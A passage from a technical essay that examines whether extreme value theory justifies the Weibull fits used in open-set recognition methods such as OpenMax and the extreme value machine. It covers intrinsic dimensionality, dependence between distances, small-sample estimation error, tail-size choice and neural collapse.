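which is one minus a Weibull cumulative curve with κ = p. Halving the distances, as the extreme value machine does, changes λ but not κ. Vignotto and Engelke's Theorem 4 adds that an estimate of ξ from the k nearest distances converges to −1/p, and in their two-dimensional simulation the estimates for known points were indeed close to −1/2.

This is the best theoretical case for a Weibull in open-set recognition, and it depends on how fast a ball's volume grows with its radius. It applies to the distance to the single nearest point, whereas the τ smallest distances together follow the power curve (δ/u)^p up to their cut-off u. A Weibull fitted to a large tail of them would have κ ≈ 1.62p, by the same calculation that gave 1.62 for uniform values.

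Feature vectors need not spread through all p dimensions. If those near x lie on a smooth surface of m dimensions, the number of points within δ of x grows like δ^m, and ξ becomes −1/m. Local intrinsic dimensionality, a concept due to Houle, covers both cases. If F is the cumulative distribution of the distance from x to other points, define

LID(r) = r F′(r)/F(r)

and take the limit as r tends to zero. For F(r) = c·r^m, the answer is m. *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) notes that the value equals the surface's dimension in the ideal case where the data near x are uniform on it. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) sets out Houle's link to extreme value theory, in which the nearest-neighbour distances are extremes of the lower tail. *ABID* (2020), on estimating intrinsic dimensionality from angles, cites the main papers by Houle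 and by Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, who developed estimators from the theory.

The connection extends to the estimators. A standard estimator of intrinsic dimension takes the k nearest distances T₁ ≤ … ≤ T_k, averages ln(T_k/T_i), and returns the reciprocal. Vignotto and Engelke's estimate of ξ is essentially the same average with a minus sign. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) states that the tail of the distances can be modelled as a Weibull distribution, while *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* names the GPD. The GPD is correct for the k nearest distances, but the difference doesn't affect the estimator, which relies only on the power law.

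### How close is the limit in high dimensions?

For p = 4,096, the formula gives ξ ≈ −0.0002 and κ = 4,096. A Weibull curve with this κ rises from 1% to 99% while the distance grows by 0.15%. The curve is effectively a step at a fixed distance, so it is of little use for producing graded probabilities.

Real data would not come near this limit anyway. For 100,000 points and a reference point, all drawn from a standard normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions, the typical distance between two points is 64√2, about 90.5, and the point nearest the reference point is about 86.7 away. The derivation assumed that the density hardly varies within a ball that reaches the nearest neighbours. But the reference point is only 64 units from the centre of the distribution, so a ball of radius 86.7 around it extends past the centre.

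LID(r) measures how far this is from the asymptotic regime. At r = 86.7 it is roughly 460, about a ninth of its limit of 4,096. It reaches half that limit at a distance of about 70, and a sample would need more than 10¹²⁰ points before we could expect a neighbour that close.

In 20 dimensions, by contrast, the same calculation puts the nearest of 100,000 points at about 2.9, compared with a typical distance of 6.3, and LID(r) there is already about 18. If deep features had an intrinsic dimension of around 20, the Weibull limit could be a fair approximation for the nearest neighbour, with ξ around −0.05.

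Many researchers think that the intrinsic dimension of deep features is far below the number of coordinates, a view called the manifold hypothesis. Published measurements suggest the same. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (2016) measured the dimension of features from VGG, an image classifier, and in most cases found lower values in higher layers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports that in almost all later studies, the estimated dimension rises in a network's early layers and falls in the later layers, which open-set methods use.

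However, Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimates do not track the true dimension. They prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if every layer is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz. Yet the estimates increase in the early layers, even for images of a single ImageNet class, so they cannot match the true dimension, even after allowing for a consistent bias. Schulte and Rügamer also show that the common estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows. They note that this matters for current models because the vectors of DINO, a family of image encoders, have grown to 4,096 numbers in its third version.

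In the Gaussian example, an estimator applied to the 100,000 points would return a few hundred instead of 4,096, because it measures how fast the number of neighbours grows at the distances where neighbours exist. A low estimate therefore doesn't prove that the features lie on a low-dimensional surface. This growth rate is arguably more useful for curve fitting than the κ of the limit theorem, but κ is a constant, while the growth rate changes with the radius, and so with the tail size and the number of training points.

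The limit also fails for language models, but for a different reason. Schulte and Rügamer observe that a finite vocabulary produces only a countable set of possible feature vectors, so the set has intrinsic dimension zero. The formula ξ = −1/m requires a positive dimension m, so it does not apply.

### Do the other classes reach the point?

The derivation also needs f(x) to be positive, meaning that points of other classes can occur arbitrarily close to x. The lower endpoint of D is zero only if they can. Vignotto and Engelke object that the extreme value machine assumes this without justification. If the endpoint is zero for every training point, all classes share the same support (the region where their density is positive), and no two classes can be perfectly separated. They call the assumption restrictive and hard to verify on data.

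It is also an odd assumption for a classifier's features, since training pushes the classes apart. The classes may already be separate in the images themselves. Schulte and Rügamer cite Brown and colleagues, who found evidence in common image data sets that images of the same class share a support that is disconnected from those of other classes.

Low intrinsic dimension makes a zero endpoint less likely. Two 20-dimensional surfaces in a 4,096-dimensional space generally don't meet, just as two random lines through a room generally don't. This leaves the extreme value machine with a problem in either case. If the features fill the space, the distances can't in practice get close to the limiting distribution, and if the features lie on low-dimensional surfaces, the point x probably isn't on the surface of any other class, so the endpoint probably isn't zero.

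The limit can still be of the Weibull type when there is a gap. Suppose x lies at a distance h > 0 from another class's m-dimensional surface, and the density on the surface is positive at the point nearest to x. A point on the surface at a small distance t from that nearest point is about h + t²/(2h) from x. The points within h + s of x therefore fill a patch whose width is proportional to √s, and their probability is proportional to s^(m/2). This satisfies the condition at the endpoint, with ξ = −2/m. But the resulting Weibull curve starts at h, and the curve in the extreme value machine always starts at zero.

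Leaving out the gap distorts the fit badly. If the tail distances are uniform between 10 and 11, their minimum minus 10 has a Weibull limit with κ = 1. A maximum-likelihood Weibull fitted to the same distances but forced to start at zero has κ ≈ 40, because its distribution function has to rise almost entirely between 10 and 11. This κ mostly reflects the size of the gap relative to the spread, not the geometry of the other class. Vignotto and Engelke's Theorem 5 shows that their estimate of ξ, which assumes the endpoint is zero, converges to zero when the endpoint is not zero. Their classifier uses this result and rejects an input as unknown when the estimate is too close to zero.

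### Distances as sums of correlated terms

Another argument for the Weibull does not involve extremes of distances at all. Burghouts, Smeulders and Geusebroek (2007), in *The Distribution Family of Similarity Distances*, argue that the entire distribution of distances from one feature vector to others should be Weibull. A Euclidean distance is the square root of a sum, with one squared difference for each coordinate. Their argument has three steps:

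1. A sum of finitely many correlated variables with different distributions follows one of the three extreme value distributions.
2. If the variables have an upper bound, that distribution is the Weibull.
3. A power of a Weibull variable is again Weibull, so taking the root changes only the parameters.

The third step is correct, but the first is false in general. If X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and X₂ = 2X₁, they are correlated, bounded and differently distributed, but their sum is uniform between 0 and 3, which is not an extreme value distribution. The second step repeats the inference from boundedness and gives the formula for the ordinary Weibull, which has no upper bound and so cannot be the exact distribution of a bounded sum.

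The first step relies on *Generalised extreme value statistics and sum of correlated variables*, a statistical physics paper in which Bertin and Clusel prove a much narrower result. They start from the fact that the largest of N values equals the smallest value plus all the gaps between neighbouring values in sorted order. An extreme value is thus a sum of correlated terms with a specific joint distribution. Bertin and Clusel generalize this joint distribution somewhat and show that the sums still converge to extreme value distributions, or to generalized versions of them, as N grows. They do not claim this for correlated variables in general, for which they say no general theory exists. Nothing suggests that squared differences between feature coordinates have the required joint distribution.

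Burghouts and colleagues later withdrew their theorems. An erratum on the proceedings page states that they had become convinced that their reasoning was "too simple as a proof of their claims".

The remaining evidence comes from experiments by Burghouts and colleagues, who used SIFT and three other hand-designed descriptors of image patches, not features from a neural network. They measured the distances from one randomly chosen vector to 100 others, fitted a Weibull by maximum likelihood, tested the fit at the 5% level, and repeated this 1,000 times. For most combinations of descriptor and patch detector, more than 85% of the fits passed. The worst combination passed only 12% of the time, which they attributed to distributions with several peaks. A mixture of two Weibulls passed at least 97% of the time for every combination. With only 100 distances per test, the test would often miss moderate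 departures from a Weibull.

These results make the Weibull a reasonable description of the bulk of such distances. They give little information about the tail, since each test used 100 distances and only a few of those were extreme. Even if the distances followed an ordinary Weibull exactly, their maxima would have a Gumbel limit, not the reversed Weibull limit that the boundedness argument for OpenMax requires.

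## Does it matter that the distances are neither independent nor identically distributed?

Both limit theorems assume that the draws are independent and come from one distribution. Distances in a feature space usually violate these assumptions, but not every violation matters. The effect depends on whether the dependence links a few distances or all of them, and on whether new inputs share the cause of the dependence.

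### Sources of dependence

The methods described so far have at least five sources of dependence:

- Network weights: training fits the weights to all the training images together, so replacing one image would slightly change the feature vectors of all the others.
- The class mean: OpenMax measures each image's distance to an average that includes that image.
- Near-duplicate images: two frames of one video have almost the same feature vector, and therefore almost the same distance to any other point.
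- Shared points: the 64,817 training points in the extreme value machine's first ImageNet batch form about two billion pairs, so each point contributes to tens of thousands of distances.
- A shared input: in meta-recognition, all the scores in a fit come from one input, and a blurred photograph may lower all of them.

Measuring distances from a class mean computed from the same images makes the distances dependent, but the effect is very small in a large class. If a class has n independent images, the deviations of any two from the mean have a correlation of −1/(n − 1) in each coordinate. For normally distributed features, the correlation between their squared distances is then 1/(n − 1)², which is less than one in a million for 1,300 images. With only two images, the two distances are always equal.

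### New inputs and training images

If we freeze the network and the class means and then draw new inputs independently, the new distances are independent, because each depends on only one input. The distances still share the same weights, but the weights are now constants. Fitting the curve to held-out images, which were not used to train the network or compute the means, would therefore satisfy the independence assumption, as long as the images were independent.

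OpenMax fits its curves to the distances of training images, and freezing the network does not make these distances independent, because the weights already depend on those images. Similarly, if we draw two numbers independently and then learn their average, either number determines the other. Network weights are a more complicated function of many more images, so the dependence between any two images is probably much weaker, but it has no simple formula as it does for the class mean. Training also makes the distances of training images differ systematically from those of new inputs, which may well be the bigger problem.

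The shared reference point is less of a problem for the extreme value machine because each fit uses only one reference point xᵢ, and once xᵢ is fixed, its distances to independently drawn points are independent. The same applies to the classifier that Vignotto and Engelke propose, which uses the distances from one new input to the training data. If the shared point is also random, the distances can be correlated. For example, two squared distances that share a point have a correlation of 1/4 when all feature vectors are drawn independently from a normal distribution with independent coordinates of equal variance.

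The machine's separate fits depend on each other. On ImageNet, each tail contains about half of the training points, so two neighbouring reference points share much of their tails. An unusual group of training points can therefore distort thousands of fits in the same direction, and the error doesn't average out across the 64,817 fits.

### Clusters of similar distances

Near-duplicates make only a few distances dependent on each other at a time. *Extremes and Related Properties of Random Sequences and Processes* (Leadbetter, Lindgren and Rootzen, 1983) extends the classical theory to stationary sequences by restricting the dependence between widely separated members. In a stationary sequence, any stretch of a given length has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. Training images have no natural order, but we can list near-duplicates next to each other so that dependent distances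 are close together.

Herrmann, Hofert and Nešlehová (2024), in *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence*, state Leadbetter's two conditions for a threshold uₙ that rises with the sample size n:

- D(uₙ) limits long-range dependence. Take two groups of values separated by a gap. The probability that both groups stay below uₙ must approach the product of their separate probabilities. The required gap may grow with n, but more slowly than n.
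- D′(uₙ) rules out clusters of exceedances. The sum n·Σ P(X₁ > uₙ and Xⱼ > uₙ), over j from 2 to n/k, must tend to zero as n and then k go to infinity.

If both conditions hold, the maximum has the same limit as for independent draws. If D(uₙ) holds but exceedances cluster, the maximum typically satisfies

P(Mₙ ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ)

for high u, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 called the extremal index. The maximum of n dependent values then behaves like the maximum of nθ independent ones. In typical cases, 1/θ is the average number of exceedances in a cluster.

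The limit is still a GEV distribution. If H is the limit for independent draws, the new limit is H^θ, and raising the GEV formula to the power θ changes its parameters as follows:

- The shape ξ stays the same.
- The scale σ becomes σθ^ξ.
- The location μ becomes μ + σ(θ^ξ − 1)/ξ, or μ + σ ln θ when ξ = 0.

Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which the clusters are easy to see. The values Zᵢ are independent with P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−1/z), and Yᵢ is a quarter of the largest of Zᵢ and the three values before it. Each Yᵢ has the same distribution as a single Z, but one very large Z produces four large Y values in a row. The largest of n values of Y is below y exactly when n + 3 values of Z are all below 4y, which has probability exp(−(n + 3)/(4y)). For independent values with the same distribution, the probability would be exp(−n/y). When n is large, the first exponent is about a quarter of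 the second, so θ = 1/4.

If the 20 images in an OpenMax tail came in groups of four near-duplicates, their distances would carry roughly as much information as five independent ones. The standard error of a Weibull shape parameter κ fitted to k independent values is about 0.78κ/√k, which is 17% of κ for 20 values and 35% for five. The fitting software would treat the distances as independent, so its users would think the fit was twice as precise as it is.

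However, the clusters would not shift the curve, because OpenMax fits exceedances, and duplicating every image would not change the proportion of images beyond any given distance. Only fits to block maxima shift, and only if near-duplicates fall in the same block. In that case, with θ = 1/4 and a Gumbel limit, the location would fall by about 1.4σ.

Clusters can also slow convergence to the limit. For the maximum of n normal draws, Herrmann and colleagues bound the error by 3/ln n if the draws are independent, and by approximately (3/ln n)^(1/4) if they have the example's cluster structure. With 1,300 draws, these upper bounds are 0.42 and 0.80. The actual errors can be much smaller, and Herrmann and colleagues also give an example in which stronger dependence speeds up convergence.

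Some methods could use one nearest-neighbour distance per training point. These distances arguably depend on each other only weakly, and in a space of few dimensions this is a good argument for the largest ones. A point has a large nearest-neighbour distance only if a large ball around it contains no other points. For two nearby points to both have large distances, an even larger region must be empty, which is much less likely, so the largest distances do not cluster and θ = 1. The smallest distances cluster in pairs, because two points that are very close together are usually each other's nearest neighbours and so have the same nearest-neighbour distance, which gives θ = 1/2.

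The argument is weaker in high dimensions. In the earlier example with 4,096 normally distributed coordinates, a ball centred on a point and reaching its nearest neighbour extended past the centre of the distribution. Balls of that size overlap heavily, so nearest-neighbour distances no longer depend only on a point's immediate surroundings.

### Autocorrelated data in hydrology

Hydrologists often deal with dependent extremes, since wet days tend to follow wet days. Serinaldi, Lombardo and Kilsby (2025), in *Non-asymptotic distributions of water extremes*, simulated daily records of 3 to 50 years using Weibull distributions and an autoregressive process, in which correlations fade with time. They set the process's parameter to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They then estimated the level exceeded once in 100 years on average, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

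The results depended on the type of model. Non-asymptotic models fit a distribution to many ordinary values and derive the distribution of the yearly maximum from it. Before fitting one, Serinaldi and colleagues thinned the data until the remaining values appeared uncorrelated. At a parameter of 0.9, only 12 to 24 of each year's 365 values remained. The model overestimated the 100-year level, and the bias grew with the correlation and the number of years. By contrast, GEV fits to yearly maxima and GPD fits to high peaks were "rather insensitive to autocorrelation".

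This is somewhat reassuring about the standard fits, but the simulations used a mild kind of dependence. Herrmann and colleagues show that a normal autoregressive process satisfies both of Leadbetter's conditions, because its correlation at lag n, multiplied by ln n, tends to zero. Its most extreme values therefore do not cluster in the limit, and neither do those of the simulated series. Near-duplicate images, however, cluster at every level. Serinaldi and colleagues also warn that autocorrelation and differing distributions slow convergence to the extreme value limit and sometimes prevent it.

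### A factor shared by every score

A blurred input can lower all of its scores together, so even scores far apart in the sequence remain dependent and D(uₙ) generally fails. To allow for dependence, Scheirer and colleagues replace independence with exchangeability, meaning that reordering the variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They argue that the limit for exchangeable scores is at most a mixture of extreme value distributions, and that under a mild further assumption it is "the same distribution as the classic case". Their suggested example of exchangeable sampling, in which "later samples do not depend on values from earlier samples", describes independence.

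Exchangeable variables can be completely dependent. Herrmann and colleagues consider a sequence in which every Xᵢ equals X₁. The sequence is exchangeable and its maximum is always X₁, so the limiting distribution of the maximum can be any distribution.

Scheirer and colleagues cite Berman (1962), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Term in Sequences of Dependent Random Variables*. As Herrmann and colleagues summarize it, the result builds on de Finetti's theorem, by which an infinite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to drawing a shared factor W once and then drawing every value independently from a distribution that depends on W. Under Berman's condition on the tails, the limit for the maximum is

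E[H(x)^A],

where H is a GEV distribution and A is a random variable that measures how much W thickens or thins the tail. For any fixed value a, H^a is again a GEV distribution with the same ξ. Averaging over different values of a gives a mixture, which usually isn't a GEV distribution.

For example, let Xᵢ = Eᵢ + S, where the Eᵢ are independent exponential draws with mean 1 and S is a shift common to all of them, distributed so that A = e^S is also exponential with mean 1. Given S, the centred maximum Mₙ − ln n has the limit exp(−Ae^(−x)), a shifted Gumbel distribution. Averaging over A gives 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic distribution, which is not one of the three extreme value types. *A limit theorem for the maximum term in a particular EARMA(1,1) sequence* (Chernick, 1980) gives another exchangeable sequence whose limit is not of an extreme value type.

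Scheirer and colleagues are therefore right that a mixture can arise, but their further step to the classical limit needs more support. The step is valid if A is constant, meaning that the shared factor has no effect on the tail, but they do not show this for recognition scores. In exceptional cases, A varies and the limit is still a GEV distribution. Herrmann and colleagues identify one such family, which requires a special form of dependence.

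With normal variables, a shared factor can remove the extreme value limit altogether. Let

Xᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ,

where Z and all the εᵢ are independent standard normal variables and ρ is between 0 and 1. Any two of the Xᵢ have correlation ρ, however far apart they are in the sequence. Since Z adds the same amount to every value, the maximum is

Mₙ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) max εᵢ.

The largest εᵢ grows roughly like √(2 ln n), but its random variation around its typical value shrinks like 1/√(2 ln n). After we subtract the typical value of the second term, only √ρ Z remains in the limit, so the centred maximum has a normal limit with variance ρ. Even for n = 1,000, the shared factor accounts for 89% of the variance of the maximum when ρ = 0.5, and for nearly half when ρ = 0.1.

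If we hold Z fixed at z, the Xᵢ are independent normal variables with mean √ρ z and variance 1 − ρ, so their rescaled maximum has the classical Gumbel limit. The shared factor changes only the location, which a fit to these values can estimate. The normal limit arose because we used the same centring for every value of Z.

Meta-recognition fits a distribution separately for each input, so the shared factor is fixed within each fit. Scheirer and colleagues could have relied on this instead of exchangeability. They would still need the scores to be independent given the input, which might not hold if a face gallery contained several members of one family.

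Conditioning also works for new inputs to a frozen network, where the weights and class mean take the place of Z. It does not work for training images, even if the training procedure treats them all alike and their distances are exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that one can extend indefinitely without changing the shared factor, but adding an image to a training set changes the weights.

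### Classes made up of several groups

Images of one class often form groups, such as photographs and drawings of dogs, but their distances can still share a common distribution. If each image comes from a randomly chosen group, the distances are independent draws from the mixture F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …, where Fᵢ is the distribution of distances in group i and wᵢ is that group's share of the images. Vignotto and Engelke likewise treat their whole training set as a sample from a weighted sum of the class densities. The limit theorems apply to the mixture if it belongs to a domain of attraction.

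The group with the heaviest tail determines the limiting distribution of the maximum, even if that group is very small. *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (2021) derives this for a mixture in which a share 1 − ε has a Weibull tail exp(−λx^τ) and a share ε has a power-law tail. The maximum has a Fréchet limit for any fixed ε > 0, because the Weibull tail eventually becomes negligible next to the power law.

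At realistic sample sizes, the tail can be a mix of both groups. Suppose that 95% of a class's 1,300 distances are exponential with mean 1 and the other 5% are exponential with mean 3. Of the 20 largest distances, those above roughly 5.05, about 12 come from the minority's 65 images and eight from the majority's 1,235. Although the limit is Gumbel, with ξ = 0, the effective ξ at this threshold is about 0.3, so the tail looks like a power law.

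A curve fitted to this tail describes neither group well. Only one image in 3,000 from the majority lies beyond a distance of 8, but about a quarter of the images in the class's tail do. An unknown input that resembles the majority could therefore lie at a distance very unusual for that group and still get only a moderate outlier probability. Splitting each class into clusters, as Li, Atoui and Li do for industrial faults, addresses this problem but leaves fewer distances for each fit.

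The theorems need an extension when the distributions differ in a fixed way, as they do for scores against a fixed list of classes. Scheirer and colleagues allow every pair of classes to have its own parameters. But their argument assumes exchangeable variables, which must all have the same distribution, so it works only if the parameters are themselves random draws. In its appendix, *When Softmax Fails at the Top* proves a version of the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem for independent variables with different distributions. If the rescaled maximum has a continuous, non-degenerate limit, that limit is a GEV distribution as long as no single variable dominates the maximum and random blocks of the variables behave alike.

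These conditions are easier to accept for the extreme value machine than for meta-recognition. The nearest images to a picture of a wolf may nearly all be huskies, but if there are a thousand husky images, no single one dominates, and a random half of the data contains about 500 of them. If a recogniser returns one score per class, the single husky score may be the highest wrong one for almost every picture of a wolf, and it will be missing from a random half of the classes half the time.

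## Can a small tail of training distances describe new inputs?

Even if a class's distances were independent and had a Weibull limit, OpenMax would have to estimate the curve from about twenty of them, all from training images. Parameters fitted to so few values vary a lot from sample to sample. The use of training images may be the bigger problem, because a network tends to place them closer to their class mean than new images of the same class, and using a larger tail does not change that.

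### Estimating a shape from twenty distances

Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Extreme Value Index*, derive the precision of a GPD fit to the k largest of n values. If ξ is above −1/2, and k is large but only a small fraction of n, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is approximately normal with standard error

(1 + ξ)/√k,

apart from a bias that depends on the threshold. With k = 20 and a true ξ of 0, the standard error is 0.22, so 95% of estimates lie between about −0.44 and 0.44. This range includes all three extreme value types.

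The type makes a large difference far from the class mean. In the earlier exponential example, 0.7% of the excesses are above 5. A typical fit with a shape estimate of −0.44 would put the upper endpoint at about 3.3, but almost 4% of the excesses are larger than that. A typical fit with a shape estimate of 0.44 would put the chance of an excess above 5 at 2.7%, four times the true value.

A small ξ takes far more data to detect. For the extreme value machine, the argument from volumes gave ξ ≈ −0.05 if deep features have 20 dimensions. Distinguishing this from zero takes about 1,400 exceedances. Keeping the tail to 1.5% of the data, as with 20 out of 1,300 images, would then require about 90,000 distances.

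The formula fails at ξ = −1/2 and below because of what happens at the upper endpoint. Near it, the GPD density behaves like a power of the remaining distance, with exponent −1/ξ − 1:

- Above ξ = −1/2, the exponent is greater than 1 and the density fades out smoothly.
- Between −1/2 and −1, the density drops so steeply that the largest observation locates the endpoint more precisely than the usual 1/√k rule allows. *Modeling Extreme Events in the Presence of Inlier* (2025) notes that the Fisher information, which normally determines the standard error, is infinite here.
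- Below −1, the density rises to infinity at the endpoint. One can make the likelihood as large as one likes by moving the endpoint towards the largest observation, so no maximum exists.

Other estimators avoid this restriction. *Multi-Quantile Estimators for the parameters of Generalized Extreme Value distribution* (2024) gives the variance of Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan's moment estimator, which works for every ξ. With 20 values, its standard error is 0.30 at ξ = −1/2 and 0.49 at ξ = −1. Even for a distribution that stops abruptly, such as the uniform (ξ = −1), the 95% range would therefore extend almost to zero.

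The standard error given earlier for the Weibull shape κ (0.78κ/√k, or 17% of κ for 20 values) also comes from a large-sample formula and is somewhat too low for small tails. Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Weibull distribution with reduced bias*, simulated 100,000 fits for each of several sample sizes and found that the errors were larger and that the fits consistently overestimated κ. The last three columns below give percentages of the true κ, and the typical error is the root mean squared error.

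| Values in the fit | GPD shape: standard error at ξ = 0 | Weibull shape: standard error by formula | Weibull shape: typical error in simulations | Weibull shape: average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 25% | 39% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 17% | 22% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 11% | 12% | 3% |

An overestimated κ makes the curve too steep. The expected bias is about 1.38κ/k. Subtracting it nearly removes the overestimate and reduces the typical error for 20 values from 22% to 19%. The fitting software will not warn users about these errors. Truong, Mphekgwana and Pal (2025) prove in *A revisit to maximum likelihood estimation of Weibull model parameters* that the maximum-likelihood equation for the Weibull shape always has exactly one solution, so any twenty distinct distances produce a curve.

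Suppose a class has κ = 1.5 and a new input lies at a distance of 2λ. Its true rejection score is 1 − exp(−2^1.5) ≈ 0.94. If only κ is uncertain, with a standard error of 17%, the fitted score could be anywhere from about 0.86 to 0.98. Including the error in the scale widens the range to between 0.82 and 0.99. About four fits in ten would give a score above 0.95, so whether a cut-off of 0.95 rejects this input depends largely on chance.

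OpenMax fits each class separately. Even if 1,000 classes all had this same curve, their fitted values would scatter over the whole range, and about 50 would fall outside it. Fitting only twenty distances per class can therefore make classes with the same curve appear different.

These error ranges assume that the tail follows a Weibull distribution and contains no near-duplicates or mislabelled images. A single bad value can cause much larger errors. *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) gives the maximum-likelihood GPD fit a breakdown point of 1/n, which means that corrupting one of the n values can move the estimates arbitrarily far.

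### Choosing the tail size

A larger tail reduces the noise but includes more of the ordinary distances, for which the limit theorem is a worse approximation. Statisticians call this a bias–variance trade-off. It is easy to calculate for normal draws, which have a Gumbel limit (ξ = 0) and closely resemble the distances in the earlier model with 4,096 independent coordinates. Drees and colleagues show that when ξ = 0, the simple estimate

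½(1 − m²/s²),

where m is the mean of the excesses and s² their variance, is as good as maximum likelihood in large samples. For 1,300 normal draws, it gives approximately the following errors:

| Tail size | Share of the data | Bias | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | −0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 7.7% | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 650 | 50% | −0.38 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

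Of these three tail sizes, 100 is the best choice. The tail of 650 is the most misleading because its 95% interval, about −0.45 to −0.30, is narrow and excludes the true value. A user would wrongly conclude that the distances have a finite upper limit.

Lecture notes for UNC's *STOR 834* (2025), a statistics course at the University of North Carolina, derive the best threshold for tails that approach a power law. They assume that P(X > x) = c·x^(−α)(1 + d·x^(−β)) for large x, apart from smaller terms. The mean squared error of the estimated 1/α is then roughly

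A·u^α/n + B²·u^(−2β),

where u is the threshold, and A and B are constants that depend on c, d, α and β. The first term is the variance, which grows as the threshold rises and fewer values remain. The second is the squared bias, which shrinks. At the best threshold, the tail size is proportional to n^(2β/(α+2β)). If α = β, for example, this is n^(2/3), so ten times as much data calls for a tail only 4.6 times as large. The formula is hard to use in practice because c, d, α and β are unknown, and estimating β and d takes even more data than estimating α.

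The three methods instead use tail sizes that were chosen by how well the system performed. Bendale and Boult compared tails of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 distances for OpenMax. With larger tails, OpenMax rejected more images from unknown classes and more "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns that a network confidently assigns to a class. But it also rejected more images from known classes. The F-measure, a single score for classification and rejection together, was highest at 20. This makes 20 a reasonable setting for that network and mix of test images, but it is not evidence that the limiting distribution begins at the twentieth-largest distance.

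In the main meta-recognition results, the tails contained 14.5% to 50% of the scores. For one face recogniser, the best tail had 200 scores, or 17%. Scheirer and colleagues report that the best tail size grows with the gallery. Extreme value theory also requires larger tails as the data grow, but they must make up a shrinking share of the data.

Rudd and colleagues used an automated search to choose the tail size τ for the extreme value machine on ImageNet, between 100 and 32,000. They trained on two thirds of the data at a time and tested how well the machine classified images when some classes were missing from training. Since the full training set was 1.5 times as large, they multiplied the selected value by 1.5, which gave 33,998. This assumes that the best tail size is proportional to the amount of data, contrary to extreme value theory. They attribute the vast majority of the variation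 in performance to τ, but acknowledge that the theory offers "no principled means" of selecting it.

### Half of the data as a tail

With 33,998 distances, the noise in a single fit is negligible. If the distances were independent, the standard error of κ would be about 0.4%. The problem is bias, because the threshold is near the median rather than the endpoint. Drees and colleagues' result requires k/n to tend to zero. If the tail is always half of the data, more data only make the fit describe the nearer half of the distances more precisely.

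That half can be very different from the edge. In the earlier example with 20 normally distributed coordinates, the growth rate of the number of neighbours is 20 in the limit, about 18 at the nearest of 100,000 points, and only about 6 at the median distance. The Weibull limit could therefore be a fair approximation for the nearest neighbour but almost irrelevant to a curve fitted to half of the points.

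Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that treating half of the data as extreme is "counter-intuitive", but say that the share of the data is probably the wrong measure. They argue that a class can have a boundary in many more directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions than in the 16 dimensions of the letters data, so more points lie on the boundary. They divide the tail size by the number of dimensions and the number of classes and get 0.17 points per dimension per class for both data sets.

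The match is less exact than it appears. For the letters, dividing 75/16 (4.69) by all 26 letters gives 0.18. But only 15 letters were known classes in that experiment, and dividing by 15 gives 0.31.

More importantly, the limit theorem does not involve the number of directions. Each fit uses distances from one point, and the approximation depends on how close the threshold is to the lower endpoint of those distances. Getting close is harder with more dimensions, since in 4,096 dimensions even the nearest of 100,000 points was far from the limiting regime. The rule also gives strange tail sizes for other data. At 0.17 points per dimension per class, 4,096 features and 1,300 images per class give a tail of about 54% of the data, however many classes there are. With more than about 7,600 features and the same number of images per class, the tail would be larger than the data set.

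The argument may still explain why a large τ worked well. Describing a boundary in many directions could well take many points, but that would be a reason to use a broad summary of the distances rather than a model of their extremes.

### Neural collapse

Training often continues after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. The feature vectors of each class then tend to contract towards their mean, a phenomenon called neural collapse. *MahaVar* (2026) credits Papyan and colleagues with first observing it, in the features from the layer before the logits. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) defines the contraction as the distance between a feature vector and its class mean approaching zero. The class means also spread out evenly, and the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

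This last property seems to favour OpenMax, which measures distances from class means, but the contraction also shrinks the distances that OpenMax fits. The logits contract too, because they are a linear function of the previous layer's features. After a complete collapse, every training distance would be zero, leaving no tail to fit.

The collapse is far from complete on difficult data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) gives the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them, using earlier experiments by Papyan and colleagues. The ratio is about 10⁻⁴ for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but more than 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet with 600 images per class. A Weibull fit to training distances is therefore at least possible on ImageNet, while on MNIST it would describe the little variation left after training.

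Measures of within-class spread can also disagree. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports on networks with six hidden layers, trained on MNIST and three other datasets of small images. As training continued, the standard ratio of within-class to between-class variation fell, but a second measure of within-class variability, also calculated on the training images, rose from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72. A low standard ratio therefore does not show how the training distances are distributed.

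### Training distances and new distances

Contraction is a problem only if new images contract differently from the training images, and there is good evidence that they can. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites experiments in which neural collapse occurred even when the training labels were random. A network can fit random labels only by memorising the images, so there is no reason to expect a new image with a random label to land near that label's mean, however tightly the training images cluster there.

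The gap should be smaller with real labels, but it does not disappear. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that, across several data sets and network designs, collapse occurs reliably on the training images but not on the test images.

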